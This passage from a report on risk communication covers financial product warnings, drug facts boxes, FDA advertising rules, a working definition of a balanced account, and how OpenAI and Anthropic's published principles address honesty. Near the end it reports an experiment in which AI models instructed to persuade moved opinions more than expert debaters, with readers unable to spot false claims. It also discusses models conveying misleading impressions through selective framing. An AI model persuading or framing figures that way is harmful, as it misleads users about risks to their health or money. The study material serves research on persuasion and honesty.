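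For crowdfunding, the fear warning tested by Delias and colleagues reduced recommendations the most, but of all the warnings that contained the facts, it improved comprehension the least. It would have looked like the best warning if the study had measured only recommendations. The differences are small, but they give no reason to think that frightening people teaches them more.

### Ordinary shares looked safer

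The new warnings on the second product also led people to rate the first product, ordinary shares, as less risky, even though everyone saw the same page about shares. Among those who saw the original small print on both pages, 59% rated the risk of shares at 6 or more out of 10. When crowdfunding carried one of the fact-based warnings, about 46% did. The drop was 6 to 12 points when the second product was crypto.

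The prominent warning may have drawn attention away from the small one. With the original small print, only 41% of people in the crowdfunding half of the experiment remembered that both products had a warning. The fact-based warnings lowered this by 5 to 9 percentage points, because more people thought that only crowdfunding had one.

The spillover affected people's advice too. The imaginary friend had saved £16,000 towards a £20,000 house deposit and wanted to buy within a couple of years. The plain facts lowered the average amount people recommended putting into crowdfunding by £462, from £1,792, but raised the amount for shares by £830, from £4,340. If both amounts came out of the same £16,000, as the study's description suggests, the friend would have kept about £370 less in savings. Every fact-based warning had this effect, for both products. Shares are safer than crowdfunding but riskier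 than a savings account, especially for money someone needs in two years.

Feddersen and colleagues had looked for this kind of spillover in the second part of their experiment and found none. Participants chose between two types of product, one with the old warning and one with the new. Seeing the new warning didn't make them think the product with the old one was safer. Delias and colleagues suggest that their own participants noticed the contrast because they compared only two products, but Feddersen's participants also chose between only two types.

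The questions may explain more of the difference. In 2020, people said whether they could lose some or all of their money, and a nearby crypto advertisement wouldn't obviously change their answer. In 2022, they gave a score out of 10, and someone who has just given crypto a 9 may give shares a 5 to show the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also recommended putting more money into shares. An assistant comparing two investments should therefore describe the risks of both in the same terms, instead of attaching a warning only to the riskier one.

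### Gentler wording for shares and funds

In December 2025, the FCA addressed warnings for mainstream investments, which are those outside its marketing restrictions for high-risk products. Its *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* explains that companies don't have to print "capital at risk" in every advertisement, or put a separate warning before any benefits, as many had thought. They must make clear that customers could lose money and give a balanced impression of benefits and risks, but they can choose the words and the order. The FCA adds that generic warnings can confuse people by distracting them from the risks that matter.

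The Investment Association, the trade body for UK fund managers, published its Risk Warnings Review on 9 April 2026 with the support of the FCA and the Treasury. A research company, The Wisdom Council (2026), surveyed 1,010 savers and investors for the association to inform the review. One stated aim was to help "eliminate the use of 'capital at risk'", so the researchers did not start from a neutral position.

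Everyone answered ten questions about the existing wording, "Capital at risk. Past performance does not guarantee future returns." They then answered the same questions about one of three alternatives.

| Wording | Main messages included "I may lose everything" | Would reconsider investing | Would start investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at risk | 38% | 44% | 23% |
| A: money invested for over five years has historically grown more than cash, but can fall | 21% | 46% | 30% |
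| B: investing for 5–10 years or more can build long-term savings, but investments can fall | 23% | 37% | 31% |
| C: growth is not guaranteed, and investments can fall as well as rise | 25% | 39% | 20% |

All three alternatives made people less likely to choose "I may lose everything" as one of the main messages. But people could pick only three messages, and wordings A and B gave them more to choose from. About half of those who read B picked "investing is for the long term", which may have taken the place of "I may lose everything" without changing what anyone believed about losses. This doesn't explain the result for C, which doesn't mention the long term.

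People's fear of losing everything was only loosely related to their intentions about investing. Wording A had the lowest share of people who took away the message that they could lose everything, but the highest share who would reconsider investing. It also made people more likely to say they would start. Wording C reduced the fear of total loss, but slightly fewer people were willing to start investing than with "capital at risk".

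The survey measured impressions and intentions but didn't test factual knowledge. Testing knowledge of losses would have been difficult because the wording referred only to "investments", and whether someone could lose everything depends on which investment they have in mind. Someone thinking of crypto would be right to say "I may lose everything". Participants in an earlier discussion group felt that "investing" now includes crypto, and 17% of those surveyed held some.

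The survey found two clear misunderstandings. About one in ten people who read wording A or B thought they couldn't get at their money for at least five years, and a similar share thought the investment "matures" after five. Advice to invest for five years or more should therefore explain whether the person can take the money out sooner.

### More money invested

Investment companies care most about whether people invest. The Investing and Savings Alliance (TISA) is another trade body. TISA's *How Do Risk Warnings Impact Investment Choice?* (2024) reports two experiments by academics at the universities of Nottingham and Leeds. TISA's members paid the participants, and Fidelity, Hargreaves Lansdown and Lloyds Banking Group were sponsors.

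In the first experiment, 2,754 people decided how to divide an imaginary £10,000 between cash, individual shares and funds for at least seven years. One group read that investments can fall as well as rise and that investors might not get back what they put in. A second group also read that over five years or more, shares and funds usually return more than cash. The extra sentence raised the average amount invested by about £500, or 10%, and a graph of long-run returns added another £200. Women invested 21% more with the message about long-run returns, and men invested 7% more.

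The second experiment, with 3,632 people, added other facts to that message. When the message explained how spreading money across many investments reduces risk, people put about £200 more into funds, but this could have been chance. Explaining the benefits of gradual investing led people to put in about £2,600 of the £10,000 bit by bit, up from £1,800, without changing the total they invested. Telling people they could take their money out at any time had no effect.

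In the foreword to the report, an adviser to TISA writes that people are more likely to invest if they understand the risks better. The experiments may support this, but the published summary gives no results from questions about risk. The extra sentence could have corrected people's exaggerated fears or just sounded like a recommendation.

The sentence is at least accurate, because "usually" fairly summarizes the figures TISA cites. Since 1899, UK shares have beaten cash over 71% of three-year periods, 76% of five-year periods and 91% of ten-year periods. Wording A in the Investment Association's survey was less careful, because it didn't mention that shares did worse than cash in about a quarter of five-year periods. However, the figures describe the market as a whole, while people in TISA's experiment could put the money into a single technology company.

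Vanguard's *Building consumer confidence* (2026) describes a survey of 2,220 people, followed by a trial of new wording with real customers in the fund manager's online process for opening an ISA. The existing text warned that investments may fall and that past performance is an unreliable guide. According to *Reframing Risk*, a commentary on the research, the new text explained that investments typically beat cash over five years and that ups and downs are normal. Fifty-four percent of people said the new text made them more confident to invest, compared with 44% for the old text, and 51% said it made them more likely to invest, compared with 40%.

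The commentary also reports that 84% of people understood from the new text that investing is for long-term goals, compared with 73% for the old text. This result comes closer to measuring comprehension, but the new text stated that point directly, and the result doesn't show whether people understood how much they could lose.

In the live trial, the new text reduced the share of people who abandoned their application by 23%. This is the only one of these experiments in which people were investing their own money. But 23% is a relative change, and *Reframing Risk* doesn't give the baseline. The share could have fallen from 40 in 100 applicants to about 31, or from 10 in 100 to about 8. The figure also doesn't show whether the people who carried on could afford to leave their money invested for years.

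### The same words on different products

The FCA's results and the industry's are compatible if people underestimate the risk of some products and overestimate the risk of others. In the crowdfunding experiment, 27% of those who saw the original small print didn't know they could lose everything, even though most start-ups fail. But earlier research for TISA found that people overestimate the chance of losing money in shares and funds. Good warnings would therefore make people more worried about crowdfunding and less worried about shares and funds.

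Telling investors that they "could" lose everything doesn't tell them how likely that is, and the likelihood differs greatly between products. A share in one start-up becomes worthless if that company fails, while a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would become worthless only if practically all of them failed. "You could lose all your money" is therefore a useful warning about the start-up but misleading about the fund. A fair warning for the fund would be "You might get back less than you put in", which is far too mild for the start-up.

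In their experiment, Feddersen and colleagues put the mini-bond warning on stocks and shares ISAs too. The proportion of people who thought they could lose all their money in one of these ISAs rose from about 54% to 88%, and the proportion who thought they could lose some of it fell from about 24% to 4%. The published figures are consistent only if the researchers also scored "all" as the correct answer for these ISAs. That's defensible for an ISA that holds one company's shares, but "some" is a better answer for one that holds a broad fund. People's scores improved, but they got no better at telling a mini-bond from a stocks and shares ISA.

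The same problem makes it hard to judge the spillover in the 2022 experiment. Delias and colleagues treat the lower risk ratings for shares as an unintended consequence, but someone who thinks people fear shares too much might welcome them. On the FCA's newer 1-to-10 scale, a fund of average riskiness, like the hypothetical one described earlier, would score 6. By that standard, the warnings made more people underestimate the risk. But the participants were using their own idea of what a 6 means, so their ratings can't show whether the warnings made their judgments less accurate.

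An assistant can name the product and describe the size of its risk. For the start-up, it could write, "Most start-ups fail, and if this one does, you will probably lose everything you put in." For the fund, it could write, "This will probably lose money in some years, and could lose a quarter of its value or more in a very bad one. It would fall to zero only if almost every company in it failed."

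### Uptake and understanding

Only the FCA's experiments systematically tested people's knowledge with factual questions. The industry studies mainly measured willingness to invest, which matters to companies that earn fees from investors. Their results may still be right, and the academics behind TISA's experiments registered their plans in advance. The FCA also had an interest, since the 2020 experiment supported its proposal to make its own warning permanent.

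A rise or fall in the number of people who invest is hard to interpret. More people may invest because they have learned that shares usually beat cash, or because the text sounds friendly. Fewer may invest because they have learned that start-ups often fail, or because a red box frightened them.

A warning's effect is easier to interpret when the right choice is fairly clear. The friend in the 2022 experiment needed the money within a couple of years, so recommending less crowdfunding was almost certainly an improvement, and recommending more shares probably wasn't. TISA's participants had at least seven years, which suits shares better, but the right amount to invest would still depend on details the scenario left out, such as whether the person had debts or other savings.

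A better test would give the same warning to people in different situations. If the warning informs them, people with ten years to wait and money to spare should become more willing to buy a share fund, and people who need the money next year should become less willing. A warning that only frightens or reassures would tend to move both groups in the same direction. An informative warning might leave the average amount invested unchanged, so researchers who measured only uptake could conclude that it had failed.

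## What did tests of medicine information show?

Drug companies in the United States can advertise prescription medicines directly to the public. Their advertisements must present a "fair balance" of benefits and harms, but often don't have to say how likely either is. Researchers have therefore tested what happens when people also get these probabilities.

### The fair balance rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, sets out the rule in *Prescription-drug advertisements*. An advertisement breaks the rule if it describes a drug's effectiveness in more scope, depth or detail than the law requires but doesn't fairly summarize its side effects and contraindications (the circumstances in which someone shouldn't take it). Companies comply if they describe harms and benefits in comparable depth and detail.

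The wording "Lowers your risk of a heart attack. May cause muscle problems" omits the size of both the invented tablet's benefit and its harm. It looks balanced because each gets one short sentence.

Companies also have to list risks in drug advertisements. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), in *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising*, a print advertisement needs a "brief summary", which generally covers every type of risk on the drug's official label. A television or radio advertisement may list just the major risks if it tells people where to find the rest, such as on a website.

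### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, designed a one-page alternative to the brief summary. Their drug facts box shows what happened in clinical trials to people who took a drug and people who didn't. A very short box for the invented tablet might look like this.

| Over ten years | Without the tablet | With the tablet |
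|---|---|---|
| Have a heart attack | 8 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Get muscle problems because of the tablet | None | 1 in 100 |

They tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, 231 people aged 35 to 70 took part in one trial and 219 in the other, all by mail. Wiencke describes the design in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first trial, everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better, with invented names but real data. One group also got a facts box for each drug, and the other got the usual brief summaries. The second trial used two drugs for preventing heart attacks and deaths, one of them a statin.

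The table combines Wiencke's figures with one from The Dartmouth's *FDA considers drug fact boxes* (2009), the share who chose the better heartburn drug.

| What people got right | Facts box | Usual text |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much the statin lowered the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

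Of the people who read the usual text, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. An equivalent mistake about the invented tablet would be to think it prevents heart attacks in at least 20 of every 100 people, although only 8 would have one without it.

The box gave people the size of the benefit, which the usual text left out. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (2020) points out that in most studies of such boxes, the comparison group didn't get the same information. The Dartmouth trials therefore show that most people can use the numbers, but not that a table works better than a paragraph containing the same numbers. The evidence was also limited for a long time. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* reports that a German guideline group found only two small trials it could include and made no clear recommendation.

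A facts box can also make it clear that a drug has little benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), which Woloshin co-wrote, includes a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It shows no meaningful difference between the drug and a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning when the two main trials are combined, alongside figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A company could describe the benefits and harms in prose, at equal length, and give readers a much better impression of the drug.

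### Why the FDA didn't require it

An FDA advisory committee backed the box in 2009, and the following year Congress told the agency to decide whether a standard summary with numbers would improve people's decisions. In *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, which gave lawmakers its final answer, the FDA accepted that numbers help people understand and remember benefits and risks, but it declined to require a standard format.

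Its main objection was that one format couldn't fit every drug. Eight FDA medical officers had tried writing the boxes in 2007 and 2008. They liked the idea but struggled with drugs that treat several conditions, or whose trials measured different outcomes in different kinds of patients. Picking only the largest or latest trial could mislead people. An outside adviser also asked how to choose which risks to include, since a risk might matter because it is severe, common, well established or irreversible.

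These difficulties are better reasons to reject a universal rule than to leave numbers out. The FDA thought a box could work for a drug with one use and straightforward trials. It also noted that an advertisement covers a whole product, while information for an individual patient could be tailored to the condition being treated. An assistant can ask which condition someone would take a drug for and give the figures for that condition alone.

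Conflicting trials are harder to deal with. Another FDA adviser suggested giving a number when the evidence supports one and a sentence or two about the studies when it doesn't, but didn't know where to draw the line. An assistant could do the same, although it would have to judge which case it was in.

### The FDA's own experiments

For its report, the FDA ran three studies of drug advertisements. In the largest, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw a print or television advertisement for a fictional drug, then answered questions without being able to look at it again. Of those who saw a print advertisement without numbers, 3% could say how many people in 100 the drug would help, compared with 42% of those who saw one with both a count and a percentage.

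The effect of the display was also measured separately from the effect of the numbers in this study. In print, 38% of people answered correctly when they saw the count without a visual aid, compared with 52% when it came with a table and 53% with a bar chart. On television, the figures were 28%, 52% and 69%. The numbers mattered most, but a table or bar chart also helped. The display may matter less in a chat than it did in this memory test, because the reader can scroll back.

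Adding numbers didn't change people's average opinion of the drug or their intention to take it. But people who saw figures for a very effective version of the drug liked it more, and were more interested in it, than people who saw figures for a less effective version. This is the pattern we would hope to see if the numbers inform people without simply encouraging or discouraging them.

One unwelcome effect was that people generally thought the more effective drug was less risky, even though both versions had identical risks. A strong benefit can apparently make a drug seem good in every way, so an assistant that gives an impressive figure for the benefit should be equally specific about the harm.

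A second study found that adding the difference between two figures ("3 percentage points higher") or a phrase such as "more likely" didn't help people remember more than the original figures alone. In the third study, telling people what happened to patients on a dummy pill helped both consumers and doctors remember the information and form a view of the drug. Stating both how many people benefited and how many didn't brought no clear improvement. The second figure may still be useful for reducing framing effects, which is what the experiments on gain and loss wording tested.

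The FDA used this kind of evidence in its 2023 guidance on presenting quantitative efficacy and risk information to consumers. The guidance is advisory and doesn't require companies to give numbers. It recommends that companies that do give them use percentages or counts such as "57 out of 100", keep to the same denominator, and include figures for the comparison group. It also recommends giving absolute figures with any relative change.

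Drug companies have a reason to leave the numbers out, because a benefit seems larger without a figure. Australians who discussed leaflets for the blood pressure drug ramipril in *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information* recognised this. One said that readers might imagine 20% when the real number was 3%, so "they shouldn't put the percentage in it".

### How many side effects to mention

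Long lists of side effects can make the important ones harder to notice. *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which FDA researchers tested a shorter list. People with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol watched a television advertisement with either the usual risk statement or one limited to serious risks and those they could do something about. Some versions added that the drug had other risks. People who got the shorter list remembered the risks better and recognised the benefits better. Mentioning that there were other risks did no apparent harm.

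NAB, the trade body for US broadcasters, supported the shorter list. It argued that long lists distract from important risks and may frighten people out of taking their medicine. Its members earn money from drug advertisements, but the experiment supports its claim about distraction.

US policy may soon move in the opposite direction. The current standards come from the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), which companies have had to follow since November 2024. They cover how television and radio advertisements present the major risks, but don't change which risks the advertisements include. Companies must use plain language, make the spoken risks at least as understandable as the rest of the advertisement, and avoid distracting sounds or pictures. Television advertisements must also show the same information as readable text while the narrator speaks.

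In September 2025, the FDA announced plans to stop broadcast drug advertisements from sending people elsewhere for the full list of risks. It argued that companies had used this option to hide serious dangers, and it expected to publish a proposed rule in December 2026. Zywicki (2026), in an opinion piece against the proposal, *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, wrote that it was still in its early stages in November. If the FDA goes ahead, companies may have to fit several pages of risks into a 30- or 60-second advertisement. Latham & Watkins thinks this could end most broadcast drug advertising.

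In *Coming Soon*, the lawyers Levy and Wasserstein (2026) object that the FDA had previously advised companies to "focus on the most important risk information rather than an exhaustive list". That advice was about print, which people can at least read at their own pace. A full spoken list is unlikely to help people understand the risks, though the government may have other reasons to want fewer drug advertisements.

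### Telling people they will probably be fine

Expecting a side effect can make someone more likely to experience it, even from a dummy pill. This nocebo effect gives doctors a reason to say "90 in 100 people don't get a headache" instead of "10 in 100 do", and the first wording seems to lower people's expectations of side effects.

In 1996, O'Connor, Pennie and Dales compared positive and negative wording with 292 patients who were deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Some read the percentages of people who avoid flu and who have no side effects. Others read the percentages who catch flu and who have side effects. The two groups were about equally likely to have the vaccine, but vaccinated patients who had read the positive version reported fewer general side effects and missed less work. Webster, Weinman and Rubin found in 2018 that volunteers given a dummy pill also reported fewer side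 effects after reading a positively worded leaflet. However, Barnes and colleagues found mixed results when they reviewed the research in 2019.

One objection to positive wording is that it hides harms. "90 in 100 don't get a headache" sounds reassuring, but a 10 in 100 chance of a headache may be a good reason to choose another drug. Counts of reported side effects are also harder to interpret for real drugs than for dummy pills. Any symptom that a dummy pill seems to cause is either a nocebo effect or something that would have happened anyway, so fewer reports are welcome. With a real drug, people may also report fewer side effects because they no longer recognise them as such, and some side effects are a reason to stop taking the drug.

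Figures for a comparison group can reassure people without this drawback. In the statin trials, people taking a dummy pill reported muscle pain almost as often as people taking the statin, so a reader who sees both figures can tell that the statin doesn't cause most of the pain. Ordinary leaflets rarely make this clear. Researchers looking for earlier studies of whether readers understand which listed symptoms a drug actually causes found none among 5,644 search results. In their own experiment, reported in *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, leaflets based on formats such as the drug facts box helped readers understand this.

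An assistant could therefore say, "About 10 in 100 people who take this medicine get a headache and 90 don't. On a dummy pill, 8 in 100 get one." It should avoid giving only the number of people who don't get a side effect, particularly if the side effect is serious and needs quick treatment.

### Tables of options

A facts box describes one drug, but a patient may also be able to choose another drug, an operation or no treatment. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, website or other tool that describes the benefits and harms of each option and usually helps people think about which outcomes matter most to them. An international group of researchers publishes standards for what decision aids should contain.

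In a 2024 Cochrane review, Stacey and colleagues examined 209 trials of decision aids. People who used one scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge than people who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to estimate the risks accurately, and more often made an informed choice that matched their values. When a clinician and patient used the aid together, the appointment took about a minute and a half longer on average.

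These results can't all be due to the table, because the aids also contained explanations and exercises, and usual care often involved no written information. But the aids show people alternatives they might not have asked about. Someone who asks an assistant "Should I take this tablet?" may not know that a different drug, or waiting six months, is a reasonable choice.

A clinician can also notice when a patient has misread the table. In the Australian discussion groups, many people confused how likely a side effect was with how severe it was. An assistant can't see that someone looks puzzled. It could ask the person to explain the risk in their own words, but many people will ignore the question.

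### Using this in a conversation

None of these experiments tested a conversation with an assistant. The finding most likely to apply to one is that people need figures for both the benefit and the harm, because this holds for tables, advertisements and decision aids. The case for keeping the list of risks short is nearly as strong, and a short list suits a conversation better than a television advertisement because the person can ask for more. A small table is worth adding when there are several options or outcomes, but a sentence may be enough for a single risk.

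For the invented tablet, an assistant might give the figures for heart attacks and muscle problems out of 100, then add, "Most muscle problems are mild, but severe muscle pain or dark urine needs a prompt call to a doctor. I can also list the rarer side effects. You could try other ways to lower your heart attack risk first. Would you like to compare them?"

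## What counts as a balanced account of a risk?

A US drug company can satisfy the fair balance rule without saying how large a benefit or harm is, so an assistant needs a better test of balance. Several definitions seem reasonable until we apply them to the invented tablet. Over ten years, the tablet lowers the number of people who have a heart attack from 8 to 6 in 100 and causes muscle problems in 1 in 100.

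### Definitions that fail

The simplest definition of balance is equal space for benefits and harms. Suppose the tablet also causes a mild rash in 1 person in 10,000. An answer with one sentence about heart attacks and one about the rash would count as balanced, even though the tablet prevents heart attacks in 200 people for every one who gets the rash. Equal space can also leave too little room for a serious harm. For example, explaining which muscle symptoms need a doctor takes longer than stating the benefit.

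An account that gives both the gain and the loss wording can still mislead. "With the tablet, 94 people in 100 avoid a heart attack and 6 have one" gives both, but 92 of the 94 would have avoided one without the tablet. The tablet therefore helps 2 people in 100, and a reader who credits it with all 94 overestimates its benefit by a factor of 47.

A balanced answer could be defined as one that contains enough information to decide. That is closer to what people need, but it's hard to know in advance how much is enough, and a cautious company will tend to include everything. A complete list can make the main harm hard to find. For example, muscle problems might be number 23 in a list of 60 possible side effects of statins. If the list came from an official statin label, many of the other entries would be effects that blinded trials don't support.

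Emphasising each outcome in proportion to its size and likelihood avoids these problems, but it requires a judgement about how bad each outcome is. If a heart attack is ten times as bad as muscle problems, the tablet's benefit outweighs its harm by 20 to 1 (2 × 10 against 1 × 1). For a roofer who thinks a heart attack is only twice as bad, the ratio is 4 to 1. Strict proportion also gives too little space to rare emergencies. Real statins cause serious muscle damage in roughly 1 extra person in 10,000 a year. Over ten years, that would be about 10 people in 10,000, compared with 200 heart attacks prevented by the invented tablet. A reader still needs to know the symptoms of muscle damage, because stopping the tablet quickly can limit it.

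The last candidate, that an answer is balanced if it isn't meant to persuade, is a poor test because readers can't check motives, and motives don't determine whether an answer is balanced. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced the first version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which included a similar rule, "Don't try to change anyone's mind". But an assistant that copies "cuts your risk by a quarter" from a press release may have no motive, and the phrase will still make the benefit look large. A doctor who badly wants a patient to take the tablet can still give all the right figures.

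### Informing and persuading

Avoiding persuasion is still a useful aim for whoever designs the answer. Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, set out how a group at the University of Cambridge tries to help people understand the evidence without leading them to a particular decision. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, list the rules:

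- Inform, not persuade.
- Offer balance, but not false balance, which means giving a weak claim the same weight as a well-supported one.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate people against misinformation, by warning them about misleading claims before they meet them.

Blastland and colleagues also recommend presenting benefits and harms in the same way, and using positive and negative framing together. They wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many scientists wanted the public to behave differently. Egger supports these rules in *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, arguing that researchers lose people's trust when they seem to be pursuing their own mission.

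The main difficulty with the first rule is that information persuades people. In the first three experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI models moved opinions by about 14 more points out of 100, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 more.

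The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and each conversation contained about 37 factual claims. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. This restriction changed several things, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible. But across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

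People were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone reading a long answer full of factual claims about a medicine or a settlement therefore probably can't tell whether it is accurate, let alone whether it leaves out the other side.

These were political arguments, and the models had instructions to win them. An assistant answering a question about a tablet normally has no such instruction, but a company could give it one, and a one-sided selection of facts could have a similar effect without any instruction. In the fourth experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. The effect on opinions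 fell from 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but that wouldn't help someone who signed a settlement the same afternoon.

Balance is worth aiming for even if no wording is neutral. Someone has to decide which figure comes first, and the experiment with the driving instructor suggests that order alone can sway people. But some wordings sway people less than others, and framing experiments can measure the difference. In the lung cancer experiment, describing survival instead of death changed the share of people choosing surgery by 17 percentage points. A format that reduced such a gap to 3 points would be a large improvement.

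An assistant can also follow a fixed order, such as always giving the number of people who have the outcome before the number who don't. The order might still influence readers, but it would be the same in every answer, and the assistant wouldn't be using it to hint at a recommendation.

### Six things to check

A balanced account shows the benefits and harms of each option in proportion to their size and likelihood. Someone checking an answer needs a more specific working definition, and these six properties are a reasonable one.

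| Property | Question for the checker | An answer about the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and absolute change | Can the reader see the chance with and without the action? | "8 in 100 people like you have a heart attack without it, and 6 in 100 with it" |
| One denominator and time horizon | Are all the figures out of the same number and over the same period? | Heart attacks and muscle problems are both per 100 people over ten years |
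| Both frames for the decisive outcome | Does the answer count the people who have it and the people who don't? | "With the tablet, 6 have a heart attack and 94 don't; without it, 8 do and 92 don't" |
| Alternatives, including doing nothing | Does the reader know what else they could do? | "You could try to lower your blood pressure first, or leave things as they are" |
| Quality of the evidence | Does the answer explain where the figures come from and how far to trust them? | "These figures come from large trials, but most of the people in them were older than you" |
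| Emphasis in proportion | Do the most important effects come first, and do minor ones get less room? | Heart attacks, then muscle problems, and the rash only if the person asks |

The decisive outcome is the one most likely to settle the choice. For the tablet it's a heart attack, and for someone saving for a house deposit it might be having too little money when they need it. Giving both frames for every side effect would double the list for little benefit.

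A single denominator can be awkward when one risk is much smaller than the others. Out of 10,000 people, 800 have a heart attack without the tablet, 600 have one with it, and 1 gets the rash. These figures are easy to compare, but many people would find "8 in 100" simpler. If the rash matters enough to mention, the assistant could describe its risk as "far fewer than 1 in 100" and give the other figures out of 100.

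Emphasis is the hardest property to check because it depends partly on what the reader values. A checker can at least catch clear failures, such as an answer that spends three paragraphs on a rash. Rare harms deserve extra space when they are serious and the reader can act on them, as with severe muscle damage.

The experiments described so far tested some of these properties separately, and the full combination is only a proposal. The checks cover how an answer presents the facts, not whether they are true. An answer with an invented baseline could pass all six, so someone has to check the numbers as well.

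### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them, honesty and human agency, bear directly on risk. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

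Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on the user's right to decide, which warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model can point out consequences the user may have overlooked, such as when someone is about to send an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual choice as their decision. An assistant following this passage could tell the 58-year-old about the muscle problems and the alternatives, but it shouldn't slant the figures because it expects the person to be glad later that they took the tablet.

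Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left its "red lines" on manipulation unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these include a commitment not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The *Model Spec* also gives incorrect medication doses as an example of a harmful mistake. It suggests remedies that include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

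In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence. When a calibrated model gives many outcomes a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The constitution treats "needless caveats" as a form of excessive caution and asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It rules out influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. It also counts as deception any false impression that Claude intentionally creates through true statements or selective framing.

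That last rule nearly covers the problem of the two true answers about the tablet, but it depends on intention. A model may write "cuts your risk by a quarter" because the phrase is common in its training data, without any intent to mislead. The claim is true, can justifiably be stated with confidence, and doesn't obviously exploit a weakness. The principles in both documents therefore allow a model to omit the baseline, switch denominators halfway through an answer, or give only one frame.

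Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it generally prefers broad principles because a model can apply specific rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, even though rules make it more predictable and easier to test. This is a fair argument against requiring six properties in every answer, since someone who asks whether they can take paracetamol with orange juice doesn't need a table. It is less convincing for questions about whether to start a long-term medicine, where the situation is familiar and researchers have tested many of the formats.

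KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on an update to OpenAI's Model Spec, reports that the company dropped most of its instructions on style so that models could follow users' preferences more closely. Those preferences may be a poor guide to communicating risk, since the most popular format in the European Commission's 2015 tests was also the one readers understood least. The article also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the written principles don't guarantee how the models behave.

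### When balance is harder

A user may read the figures for the tablet and reply, "Just tell me what to do." Refusing would be unhelpful, and a balanced account can include a recommendation. The assistant could say, "I'd lean towards taking it, because a heart attack is much worse than the typical muscle problem. If your work depends on your strength, you might reasonably decide otherwise." The assistant should state the value judgement behind its recommendation and give the same figures it would have given if it had recommended against the tablet. A user who disagrees with the judgement can then use those figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

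An assistant shouldn't soften the numbers to comfort a frightened user. Sometimes the accurate figure is reassuring, as "1 extra woman in 7,000" would have been in the 1995 pill scare. But if a treatment has a 40 in 100 chance of a serious complication, no accurate figure will be comforting. The assistant can use a gentle tone, start with what the user can do, and ask whether the user wants the numbers now, but it shouldn't say "most people are fine" and omit the 40 in 100 figure.

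In an emergency, a balanced account could do harm. If a man with crushing chest pain asks whether he can wait until morning, the assistant should answer "Call an ambulance now", without mentioning the chance that it's only indigestion. It can explain its reasons after he has called. Leaving that out is justified when delay is dangerous and almost anyone who understood the risks would make the same choice. Few questions about investments or settlements meet both conditions, even when an offer is advertised as ending tonight.

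The user's right to decide is also weaker when other people bear the risk. Suppose an allergy tablet makes a coach driver sleepy and raises the chance of a serious crash from 2 to 3 in 10,000 a year. The driver might accept the extra 1 in 10,000 to relieve the allergy, but each crash would also endanger 50 passengers who had no say. The assistant should describe the risk to the passengers separately, so that the driver doesn't consider only the small risk to themselves. It can also argue openly against driving, since the driver can see that the assistant is trying to persuade them and can check its reasons.

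Sometimes the evidence is too limited to give a reliable number. If a study gave a new supplement to 20 people and none had liver damage, the true risk could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a study of 20 people would find no cases about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). "No liver damage was seen in trials" makes the supplement sound much safer than that. An assistant should say, "None of the 20 people who took this in a study had liver damage, but 20 people is too few to rule out a fairly common problem."

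Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty in news and statistics makes people distrust the source. People recognised the uncertainty, but stating it as a numerical range did little or no damage to their trust. Companies may have a similar worry about letting their assistants admit uncertainty.

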